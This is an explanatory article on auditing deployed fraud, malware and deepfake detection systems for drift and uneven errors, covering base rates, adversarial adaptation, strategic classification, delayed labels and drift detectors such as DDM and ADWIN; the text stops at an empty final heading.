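# Auditing deployed detection systems for bias and drift as manipulators change tactics

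## How detection systems work and the ways they go wrong over time

A detection system is a model or set of rules that scores cases and flags some of them as suspect, together with the people who review the flags. Banks run such systems on payments, stock exchanges on trades, welfare agencies on benefit claims, police forces on people and places, and online platforms on accounts and posts. Some of the people behind those cases change what they do to avoid detection, and everyone else's habits change too. A system that was accurate and even-handed at launch may therefore not stay that way, so auditing a deployed system means measuring it again at intervals.

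Detection systems look for different things in different fields. Card fraud is using a card or its details without the holder's permission. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts 3.78 million cases in 2025, most of them remote purchases with stolen details. Welfare fraud is claiming benefits by misstating or hiding facts such as income or a partner. Money laundering is moving the proceeds of crime through accounts and businesses until they look lawful. Market abuse covers trading on inside information and manipulating prices, for example by placing orders the trader means to cancel. Fake content is a review, account, image or video made to pass as genuine.

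### From case to label

Payment fraud is the clearest example of the detection process. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe how an anti-fraud department works, drawing on their experience at the travel site Booking.com. Other kinds of detection follow roughly the same steps.

A detection system starts with a case that needs a decision, such as a payment, a new account, or a benefit claim. Software turns the case into features, which are measurable facts such as the amount, the shop's terminal, the hour, or how often this card has paid this shop before. A model combines the features into a score for how suspicious the case looks. Hand-written rules usually run alongside the model, because investigators who spot a new trick can write a rule to catch it until the model learns the pattern.

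Someone has to set a threshold, and the system flags cases that score above it. Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026), in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, point out that a higher threshold eliminates some false alarms but lets more illicit transactions through, so the right setting depends on how many cases the analysts can handle and how much risk the organisation will accept. Some teams use two thresholds. In the arrangement that Deng (2026) analyses in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, the system approves low-scoring payments, blocks high-scoring ones, and sends those in between to an analyst.

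Human review comes next, and it is slow. Analysts gather evidence, decide whether the suspicion holds and write down why. They can review only a limited number of cases, and a long run of false alarms makes them less attentive. The organization then releases the payment, asks the customer for more proof, cancels the order, closes the account or reports the matter to the authorities. An honest customer who loses an account or a benefit payment to a false alarm is harmed, even if someone quickly reverses the decision.

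Last, the organisation records a label, such as "confirmed fraud" or "legitimate". Labels come from the organisation's own investigators or from outside sources, such as a card issuer passing on a cardholder's complaint. According to Tax and colleagues, labels from investigators take minutes to days, and outside labels take days to weeks. But UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases in its 2025 figures probably began well before 2025.

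Other labels never arrive, or are wrong when they do. When a system blocks a payment automatically, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent, so it remains only a suspected fraud. A fraud that nobody notices stays in the records as a legitimate payment. For this reason, Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021) warn in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* that the "not fraudulent" labels in bank data deserve much less trust than the "fraudulent" ones. A label is a stand-in for the ground truth, which is what the case really was. The difference matters more because the labels also train the next version of the model.

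### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

Three measures describe how well a system flags cases. All three refer to ground truth, so this invented example assumes the truth about every case is known. A payment company handles 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detection system flags 800 of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
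|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the system flags (800 out of 1,000, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags (4,995 out of 999,000, or 0.5%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. Here it is 800 out of 5,795, or 13.8%, so roughly six in seven flagged cases involve an honest customer.

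Most people find that last figure surprising, since a system that catches four frauds in five and troubles one honest payment in two hundred sounds rather good. The reason is rarity. For every fraudulent payment there are 999 honest ones, and half a percent of a very large number swamps 80% of a small one. Written out, with the base rate meaning the share of all cases that are bad:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

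If fraud were ten times as common and nothing else changed, precision would be about 62%. To reach 50% precision at the original base rate, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.08% without losing any recall. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate limits software that watches for computer break-ins, and that the rate such software needs may be unattainably low.

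Real payment fraud is often rarer than in the example. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives 17.06 million fraudulent payments out of 111.05 billion made with European cards in 2024, or 0.015%. For remote card payments, the rate was 0.068%. These figures count only fraud that succeeded, so the rate of attempts is higher. Still, at a base rate of 0.015%, the system in the example would have a precision of only 2.3%.

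Rarity also makes accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, nearly useless. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues describe a dataset with 3% fraud, where a model that calls everything legitimate is 97% accurate but catches no fraud. In the payments example, the detection system is less accurate than one that never flags anything, at 99.48% compared with 99.9%.

Detection systems can have high precision, though. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen funds. In its first month of live use, it raised 302 alerts, of which 89% were correct, compared with 211 a month and 61% for the bank's older rules. It therefore produced about 269 correct alerts instead of 129, a large improvement, although measured over only one month. Precision is easy to measure because analysts review every alert anyway.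 Recall also depends on how many mules both systems missed, which cannot be determined from alerts alone.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in how their features relate to the truth. In the usual notation, x is a case's features and y is what the case really is, fraudulent or honest. Drift can change P(x), how common each sort of case is; P(y), how common fraud is overall; or P(y|x), the chance that a case with given features is fraudulent. A trained model is in effect an estimate of P(y|x) at the time of training.

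When only P(x) changes, the mix of cases shifts but each kind of case stays as risky as before. During December holiday shopping, for instance, honest customers spend more, at odd hours, and in shops that are new to them. If the system treats those features as mildly suspicious, its false-positive rate might rise from 0.5% to 0.7%, and the company in the example would have 6,993 false alarms instead of 4,995.

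The organisation can cause the same problem itself by collecting more data, even if manipulators change nothing. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator, and so matches five on average. The system flags about 226 innocent people per million. If the operator adds 200 similar indicators and keeps the threshold at 15, the average rises to six matches, and the same formula gives about 1,400 innocent people flagged per million.

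A change in P(y) means that fraud becomes more or less common while fraudulent and honest cases each look as they did. Strictly, P(y) cannot change by itself, because it is the average of P(y|x) over all cases, but the term is used for changes in proportion only. For instance, the EBA and ECB report that the fraud rate for e-money payments fell from around 0.013% of transactions in 2022 to 0.011% in 2024. If fraud in the payments example halves to 500 cases, with recall and false-positive rate unchanged, the system catches 400 frauds, raises nearly 5,000 false alarms, and has a precision of 7.4%. It distinguishes fraudulent from honest payments as well as before, but anyone who watched only precision would conclude that it had got much worse.

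The third kind, a change in P(y|x), does the most damage because the same features come to mean something different. In Britain, the average loss in a case of remote-purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled, according to UK Finance. Unless honest purchases shrank similarly, a small online purchase is now more likely to be fraudulent than it was, and a model trained on the 2016 cases would underestimate that risk. Similarly, the share of fraudulent bank transfers in which the criminal talks the account holder into paying rose from 55% to 71% by number between 2023 and 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. In those cases the real customer makes the payment, quite possibly on their usual phone, so signs that the customer is genuine are weaker evidence that the payment is safe than they used to be.

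Some writers call only this third kind "real" drift and use "virtual" for changes that do not alter P(y|x). *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) uses the terms this way and describes how a model that nobody updates keeps applying last period's probabilities to this period's payments and performs much worse than its owners expect.

Drift has overlapping causes: manipulators respond to being caught, honest customers change their habits, and the organisation alters its own website or its other detectors. Tax and colleagues give the example of a shop that improves the fraud check at login. Thieves stopped at login no longer reach the payment page, so the payment model has to detect a different population of thieves, even though nobody has changed the model.

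The three kinds also differ in how soon they can be detected. A change in P(x) is visible at once because the features arrive with the case. The other two can usually be confirmed only when labels arrive. Until then, a shift in P(y|x) is detectable only if P(x) changes as well, and that change may be very small. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a complete change in the fraudsters' behaviour alters only 0.1% of payments.

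### Validation, monitoring and audit

Organisations check their systems in three ways, and people often confuse the terms for them. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other American bank regulators in April 2026, is a convenient guide to how the terms are used in banking.

Validators check whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie by examining its design and data and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. They generally do this before the model is first used. If nobody repeats the validation, its results cover only the cases that were available at the time.

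Monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use. It checks whether performance still meets expectations as products, customers and market conditions change, and it can prompt a recalibration or a rebuild. The guidance treats monitoring as part of validation, which is one reason the two are confused. In practice they differ in frequency and depth. Monitoring tracks a set of numbers week by week and detects only problems that show up in those numbers.

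A periodic audit is a scheduled examination by people who neither built the system nor run it. Under the guidance, internal auditors judge whether the bank's validation and monitoring are rigorous, but generally do not redo them. Auditors of welfare, policing and platform systems often go further and measure the system themselves. Auditors can also examine things that the monitoring team never thought to track, or had reasons not to.

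An auditor of a detection system has two main questions. Does it still work? And on whom do its errors fall?

Launch-day evidence cannot establish a system's current risk for long, as Deng proves. The payments that a system approves automatically today do not have labels yet. Two worlds could therefore have identical records up to this moment, with the same scores and past labels, even though all of today's approved payments are honest in one and fraudulent in the other. No calculation on the records can tell these worlds apart. Any claim about current risk therefore rests on an assumption about how fast things can change, and the older the evidence, the more the claim depends on that assumption. The same logic holds for milder, more realistic cases.

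The second question needs its own measurement because totals hide differences between groups. Suppose one group of customers makes 80% of the honest payments in the example and another makes 20%. A false-positive rate of 0.4% in the first group and 0.9% in the second still gives 4,995 false alarms. The overall rate is the same as if the system treated both groups alike, even though it flags honest payments from the smaller group more than twice as often.

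That split can change even if the total does not. If fraud shifts towards small online purchases and the company retrains its model to match, the false alarms will tend to move to honest people who make many such purchases, who may not be the people flagged before. Small differences in exposure can also have large effects. In Pollanen's model, a group whose members match six indicators by chance instead of five, perhaps because they live near places that the system monitors, gets about six times as many false alerts under the same threshold. A finding of no disparity at launch applies only to the model, threshold and population tested, all of which will have changed by the next audit.

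## How manipulators adapt to a detector

The detection system itself causes some drift, known as adversarial drift. Manipulators learn which of their cases the system blocks and change their methods so that more get through. Eventually the organisation notices and retrains the system on the new cases, and the cycle starts again. Email spam was an early example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers beat the first statistical filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Once the filters could detect these tricks, the spammers found others.

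Ordinary drift, such as the December shopping rush, happens regardless of what the detector does. Adversarial drift depends on which detector is running, and Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods designed for ordinary drift do not account for this. A model that fits last month's fraud perfectly can become outdated soon after its release, because the release gives fraudsters a reason to change tactics.

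### What manipulators do and what an auditor sees

The most direct way for manipulators to adapt is to make their cases look more like honest ones. Fraud then becomes more likely among cases with features that used to indicate safety, so P(y|x) changes. P(y) stays the same, and P(x) barely changes because fraud is rare and the disguised cases resemble honest ones. The detector's recall falls, but its false-positive rate stays the same.

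An auditor can easily mistake adaptation for a drop in fraud. If half of the frauds that the payment company's system used to catch now get through in disguise, its precision falls to 7.4%, the same as when fraud halved and nobody adapted. Only labels for the cases that the system let through can distinguish the two explanations. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) shows that monitors tracking only features can miss the change entirely.

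Manipulators can also keep their methods and move to a channel that the detector does not monitor. P(y) then falls in the monitored channel and rises in the other. In the monitored channel, P(y|x) also falls for the features that the departing fraudsters used to show, while P(x) changes only slightly. An auditor who examines only that channel sees fewer frauds and lower losses, which looks like success. Comparing losses across all channels would reveal the move. This kind of shift may partly explain why a growing share of fraudulent bank transfers involve a criminal persuading the account holder to pay, since better login checks do little to prevent such transfers.

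Probing means sending trial cases to find out what the system accepts. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* reports that fraudsters test systems constantly and place many more orders when they find a gap, so the fraudulent share of transactions jumps. The trials change P(x) a little. The rush that follows raises P(y), as well as P(y|x) for the kind of case that gets through. An auditor may see a run of similar small cases, and later an unusual number of scores just below the threshold. Unlike good imitation, probing can leave traces before the main losses occur.

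Finally, manipulators can corrupt the labels that the organisation uses for retraining, for instance by disputing payments that were genuine. Researchers call this poisoning, as opposed to evasion, which means getting past the current model. The true P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) may stay the same, but the P(y|x) in the organisation's records no longer matches the true one, so the next model learns the wrong relationship. An auditor who tests that model against the same records will find nothing wrong. Its measured accuracy may even improve, because the model and the labels now share the same errors. To detect poisoning, someone has to reinvestigate a sample of cases without relying on the recorded labels.

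### Detection as a game

Researchers have modeled this contest formally, mainly to work out how to design a detector whose targets will react to it. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary receives a fixed gain for getting a malicious case past the classifier but loses something with every change to a feature. For example, a spammer who rewrites a message too heavily no longer sells the product. The adversary looks for the set of changes that would push the case's score below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

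The classifier can then work backwards. If A(x) is the disguised version of a malicious case x, the probability of seeing features x′ in a malicious case becomes

P(x′ | malicious, after disguise) = sum of P(x | malicious) over every x for which A(x) = x′

An innocent-looking message thus becomes more suspicious if many spam messages would look like it after the cheapest disguise.

Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When simulated spammers could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter designed to account for such additions missed 93 and flagged no legitimate messages.

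That recovery depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must know each other's costs and gains, and the spammer must know the filter's model in full. The training data must be clean, and innocent senders must never change their behaviour. Real manipulators usually have to guess at the model from what gets through, some tamper with labels, and honest customers change their habits.

Dalvi and colleagues ran a game between spammers and a spam filter for many rounds, and it never reached a stable state. Spammers added words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. Those words became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them in a message's favor. Spammers then dropped the words until the filter again treated them as signs of legitimate mail, and then went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, so an auditor who happened to measure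 it only in good rounds would have reported a stable system.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set up the game differently. The designer publishes a classifier f, and each person who faces it may then change their features from x to x′. They choose x′ to maximise benefit minus cost:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person will change their features only if c is below 2. The designer anticipates this and picks the f whose decisions best match the correct labels for people's original features.

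Hardt and colleagues describe a school that uses the number of books in a home to predict a pupil's success. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the school wants pupils whose homes have at least 50 books, and that each extra book costs a family 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books, at a cost of 1.95, but not 40. If the school sets its threshold at 89 books and every family knows the rule, only families that started with 50 or more will find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wants. But a suitable family with 60 books must now buy 29 more, and if it does not know the rule, the school rejects its child. Tightening a detector against manipulators can burden honest people in the same way, and may burden some groups more than others.

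Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when the cost function has a simple structure like this one. For general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Their approach also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed cost function was only roughly right.

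The model assumes that people know the classifier and respond perfectly, and that the designer knows their costs. Fraud detectors are rarely public, although Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, since information leaks and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. The assumption about costs is even harder to meet, because a bank does not know what a disguise costs a criminal group, and a new tool can quickly make an expensive disguise cheap.

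### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens when an organisation keeps retraining. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data that the model will later face. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears when the organisation uses that model. A model θ* is a stable point if

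θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss over cases drawn from D(θ*)

Once θ* is in use and people have reacted to it, no other model would do better on the resulting cases, so retraining on them returns θ*.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the cases shift for a given change in the model, γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss function curves, and β measures how strongly the loss function's slope can respond to changes in the model or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever, much as the spam filter alternated between two levels.

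Strategic classification is a special case. In their simulation of credit scoring, loan applicants want a lower predicted risk and pay a cost that grows with the square of any change they make. An applicant therefore chooses x′ to maximise

−θ·x′ − |x′ − x|² ÷ 2ε

and the solution is x′ = x − εθ. Applicants shift each feature that they can control in the direction that lowers their score, and they shift it further when changes are cheap. Cheap manipulation means a large ε. It follows that a tool that lowers the cost of disguise could stop a retraining process from settling, even if it used to settle reliably.

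A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. When ε is small, the stable point lies close to the best available model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable point is the worst model of all, at values of ε for which retraining still converges. Even after retraining has stopped changing a model, an auditor still has to measure whether the model catches fraud.

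Real manipulators most clearly violate the assumption that D(θ) stays fixed, under which using the same model at two different times would produce the same cases. Manipulators acquire better tools, share what they have learned, and remember what worked before, so the stable point keeps moving.

### How quickly malware detectors age

Malware is software written to harm or take over a device. It is useful for studying how detectors age because large archives record when each program appeared. Researchers can train a detector on older programs, then test it without retraining it on newer programs in the order they appeared.

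In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed how much the time order of training and test data affects a detector's measured performance. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two well-known detectors. They measured F1, a combination of precision and recall that equals 1 for a perfect detector. When they split the apps from all three years at random, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Random splits inflate scores because they put relatives of nearly every test program into the training data, whereas a detector in real use meets new families. The ranking of detectors can change too. A third detector, based on deep learning, did worse than the better of these two for the first few months but better over the full two years. The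 extended *TESSERACT* (2024) adds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

More recent results show that how much detectors age varies widely. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) tested several detectors on five datasets in time order. The table gives the average monthly recall of XGBoost, a commonly used type of model, in three versions: frozen after its initial training, updated using its own confident predictions as labels, and retrained with true labels.

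| Files and test period | Frozen | Updated with its own predictions | Retrained with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android (Drebin features), July 2020 to December 2021 | 34.4% | 43.4% | 58.8% |
| Android (APIGraph features), July 2013 to December 2018 | 57.3% | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| Windows (BODMAS), April to September 2020 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Windows (EMBER), February to December 2018 | 88.6% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
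| PDF, six weeks in 2012 | 96.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The gap between the frozen and the fully retrained model roughly measures how much performance is lost as a model ages. It is about 24 percentage points in the first Android dataset and 25 in the second, but less than one point in BODMAS. Age does not explain all the missed malware, since even with true labels the model misses two fifths of it in the first row. On both Android datasets, the frozen model's false-positive rate was below 1%, so its problem was missed malware rather than false alarms, as we would expect when malicious programs change more than harmless ones.

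Updating a model with its own predictions avoids the wait for labels but has risks. On the second Android dataset, it more than doubled the false-positive rate, from 0.97% to 2.26%. Even without a manipulator, wrong predictions can become training labels and lead the model to repeat the same errors. One rival method that Alam and colleagues tested on EMBER eventually flagged 91.8% of harmless files.

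### Deepfakes and generative AI

Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings that someone has generated or altered with AI. Methods for making deepfakes change whenever a developer releases a better generator. Most developers are presumably trying to make realistic pictures, not to defeat detectors, but once manipulators adopt their generators, the effect is the same as that of deliberate imitation.

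*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had shared or flagged in 2024. It reports AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Open-source detectors' AUC was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on the academic datasets their developers had tested them on. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images.

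Ageing explains only part of that loss. People often submitted items because they could not tell whether they were real, so the new test was also harder. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that better training settings alone raised one simple image detector's accuracy on the same benchmark by 18 points, to 81%. The clearest sign of ageing in the study by Chandra and colleagues is that two unmodified video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other videos. The gap shrank to 5.4% after the detectors were trained further on data that included such videos.

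*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) offers a better measure because it uses images collected in the same way for every period. Its 10,866 AI-generated images come from posts on X that users had marked as misleading between 2023 and 2025, and are matched by year with real images that carried false captions. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 74.7% of the fakes from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3, a general-purpose AI model, fell from 82.2% to 62.2%. False-positive rates stayed fairly steady, as they would under imitation. The labels are imperfect, with 91% agreement in a manual check of the AI-generated images, and the general-purpose models may have seen some of the older images in training, which would exaggerate their decline.

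Other results from 2026 differ on how much worse detectors perform on new generators. *DF26* (2026) reports that two video detectors scored AUCs of 0.498 and 0.631 on its benchmark of videos from generators new to them, compared with 0.943 and 0.923 on an established benchmark. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) finds much smaller effects for five image detectors that share the same training data. On 14 generators released after December 2024, each detector's average AUC was between 0.003 higher and 0.059 lower than on the full set of 33.

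One possible explanation is that detectors do worse on unfamiliar fakes, and a generator's release date is only a rough guide to how unfamiliar its fakes are. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examines 21 generators from 2016 to 2024 and finds that newer ones were somewhat harder to detect. But once the analysis allowed for how well the detector handled each generator, release date had no significant effect on how misleading the detector's confidence scores were. With only 21 generators, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Still, an auditor would learn more from testing a detector on each current type of fake than from knowing when the generators were released.

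Human reviewers drift as well. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged whether voice recordings were real. They recognised fakes about as well as participants in a smaller 2021 study (71.2%, compared with 72.9%), but they mistook 35.9% of real recordings for fakes, up from 27.3%, apparently because people had become more suspicious of everything. If a detection system's reviewers change in the same way, its false alarms could rise even if the software stays the same. The study's automatic detector barely changed, at 95.5% in 2021 and 94.5% in 2026. If its developers updated it in between, that stability is evidence of good maintenance rather than slow ageing.

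It is much less certain how much generative AI has sped up changes in fraud tactics. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of AI-generated images and videos that users flagged on X often surged after major releases. Flagged images rose when OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator reached free users in April 2025, and flagged videos rose after the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. This timing suggests that manipulators take up new tools quickly, but it is a correlation based on misleading posts on one platform, and it doesn't show how often payment or benefit fraudsters change their methods. The formal models do suggest one difference from older tactics. A public release makes disguise easier for every manipulator at once, so a detector's recall may drop in sudden steps instead of declining smoothly.

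## Tracking accuracy when confirmed outcomes arrive late

An organisation can measure a drop in recall directly once it learns which of the cases it let through were bad. Card issuers usually learn this weeks or months later, when cardholders spot unfamiliar payments on their statements and complain. The issuer may then reclaim the money from the shop's bank (a chargeback). The label delay is the time between the system's decision and the arrival of the confirmed outcome, or label. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts it at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where lenders must wait to see whether borrowers repay. According to Solozobov, payment companies commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more before judging it. Cases that never get a label, such as blocked payments, need other methods.

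### Quick labels and late labels

Research on delayed labels in card fraud largely starts with *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015). In its set-up, investigators check the 100 riskiest payments each day and label them at once. Every other payment is labelled seven days later, as fraudulent if the customer has complained and genuine if not. The quick labels are recent but unrepresentative, because the detector chose which payments to check, while the late labels cover the remaining payments but describe fraud from a week earlier.

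Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested detectors on more than 29 million European card payments from 2013 and 2014, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. A model trained on the quick and late labels together had a precision of 56% on its daily alerts in both periods. Training a separate model on each kind of label and averaging their scores raised precision to 70% in the first period and 66% in the second. The quick labels are so few that they have little influence in a combined training set.

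An auditor can likewise use the quick labels to measure the precision of alerts within days, but needs the late ones to measure recall. Seven days is very short compared with the delays above. If an auditor finalizes the labels after a week, any fraud that customers report in the second month counts as a genuine payment, and measured recall is too high.

### Comparing cohorts at equal age

Fraud counts for recent months are too low because some frauds have not been reported yet. Investigators confirm flagged frauds quickly, so most of the unreported frauds are ones the system failed to flag. Measured recall for those months is therefore too high.

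Suppose the payment company has 1,000 frauds every month, and customers report 40% of the missed ones within a month, 80% within three months and all of them within six. True recall was 80% in January and fell to 70% in June. A cohort is all the payments from one month, and its age is the time since that month ended. The table shows the recall the company would measure for each cohort.

| Age of cohort | January | June |
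|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 85% |
| 3 months | 83% | 74% |
| 6 months | 80% | 70% |

At the end of July, the January cohort is six months old and the June cohort is one month old. An auditor who compares the latest figures sees recall rise from 80% to 85%, although it has fallen by ten points. Comparing both cohorts at one month old gives 91% and 85%, which reveals the fall but not its full size. The company therefore has to store what it knew about each cohort at each age instead of overwriting old labels with new ones.

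Equal-age comparison assumes that customers report fraud as fast as they used to. If manipulators move to scams that victims notice later, and customers report only 20% of June's missed frauds in the first month, June's measured recall is 92%, slightly better than January's. An auditor can partly check this assumption by looking at how long reports took in older cohorts, but that won't reveal a very recent slowdown. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) shows that late labels bias an estimate if the delay depends on the model or the label, and otherwise only make it out of date. In card fraud the delay depends on both, so the estimate is biased.

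### Later test periods, rolling windows and calibration

Auditors can test a new model on data from after its training period, as the malware researchers did. When labels arrive late, the training set must contain only those that had arrived by the training date. A model built on 1 July, for example, should learn only from labels the company held that day, even if the auditor now knows more. The test cohort must be old enough for most of its frauds to have been discovered.

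Researchers often use a different procedure, test-then-train, in which the model scores each case and then immediately learns from its label. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, point out that this assumes labels arrive without delay. They compared 15 models with delayed labels and rescored cases still awaiting labels after the models had learned from 100 more. Rescoring recovered the accuracy lost to the delay when the data were drifting, but not when they were stable. It could help investigators find missed fraud sooner, but an auditor should still grade the original score, because the payment was approved based on that score.

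For a deployed model, auditors usually repeat the measurement over a rolling window, such as the latest three months of mature data. A short window reveals changes sooner but may contain too few frauds, or none, in which case recall is undefined. If a type of fraud makes up a share p of payments, a window of W payments contains none with probability (1 − p)^W. With 50 such frauds per million payments, the window needs about 92,000 payments for a 99% chance of containing at least one. Prati and de Faria show that label delay adds its full length to the window. The payment company handles 92,000 payments in about three days, so with a two-month delay the window must reach back two months and three days. One fraud is enough to calculate recall, but a useful estimate needs many more.

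The formula also assumes that frauds arrive independently, but they often come in bursts. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, the formula predicted that under 1% of windows would contain no case of a rare class, but the actual share was about 58% because the cases came in bursts.

A calibration check tests whether scores still correspond to the same probability of fraud. The auditor groups mature payments by score and compares the predicted share of fraud in each group with the actual share. If the model gave 10,000 payments an average fraud probability of 2%, about 200 should turn out to be fraudulent. Finding 300 would be strong evidence that P(y|x) has changed, because the excess is about seven standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation). In an immature cohort, the same model could appear to overestimate fraud only because some reports had not arrived.

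Calibrated scores can also fill in for missing labels. Prati and de Faria count each payment that is still awaiting a label as a fraction of a fraud, so 50 payments that each have a 2% probability of fraud count as one fraud. They replace the fractions with real labels as these arrive. On real data, this corrected recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision and the false-positive rate. The calibration relies on labels that have already arrived, so the estimates are also out of date after a sudden change in tactics.

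### DDM and ADWIN

Error-rate detectors automate the search for a change. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced, takes as input whether the model was right or wrong on each case. After i cases, with an error rate of p so far, the standard error is s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ i). DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, and compares the current values with them:

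warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

After a drift alarm, the organisation trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning.

DDM works poorly on the payments example, even with instant labels, because the false alarms are so numerous that they hide a serious loss of recall. The system makes 5,195 errors in the first month, of which 4,995 are false alarms and 200 are missed frauds. If recall falls to 70% in the second month, errors rise to 5,295. At the end of that month, p + s is about 0.530%, still below the warning level of 0.534%. But if the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7% during Christmas shopping, DDM will typically signal drift within three days.

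A better approach is to monitor recall and the false-positive rate separately, since neither changes just because fraud becomes more or less common. In Prati and de Faria's tests, a drift detector built this way raised no extra false alarms when only the class proportions changed, whereas detectors that tracked the error rate did.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, takes the same right-or-wrong input but keeps only a window of recent outcomes. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, and if their averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals drift and drops the older part. The number of cases it needs to detect a change grows with the inverse square of the change's size, so a change half as large takes about four times as many cases.

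Both methods rely on labels arriving soon after the decision. An organisation can feed them labels as they arrive, but then they compare whichever cases happened to be labelled at the same time, and any alarm is late by at least the time a label takes to arrive. If the organisation instead treats payments as genuine until they are reported as fraud, every missed fraud initially counts as a correct decision.

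A model that updates itself can also cause an alarm to miss a change, by adapting before enough errors accumulate. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an alarm that adds up excess errors until the total crosses a threshold. With a strict threshold, the alarm caught none of 100 changes that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points. With a looser threshold, it missed 8% of changes of about that size but 96% of those that raised the error rate by 50 points, because the model adapted faster to larger changes. ADWIN missed fewer than 5% of changes above 30 points when it checked after every case. With the software's default of checking every 32 cases, it missed more than half of changes above 35 points.

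Labels arrived instantly in these simulations, so a real fraud model, whose labels arrive late, would adapt more slowly. A missed alarm matters less if the model has recovered, but the organisation still doesn't learn that tactics changed. Running a frozen copy of the model alongside the live one would preserve evidence of the change.

### How many frauds a test needs

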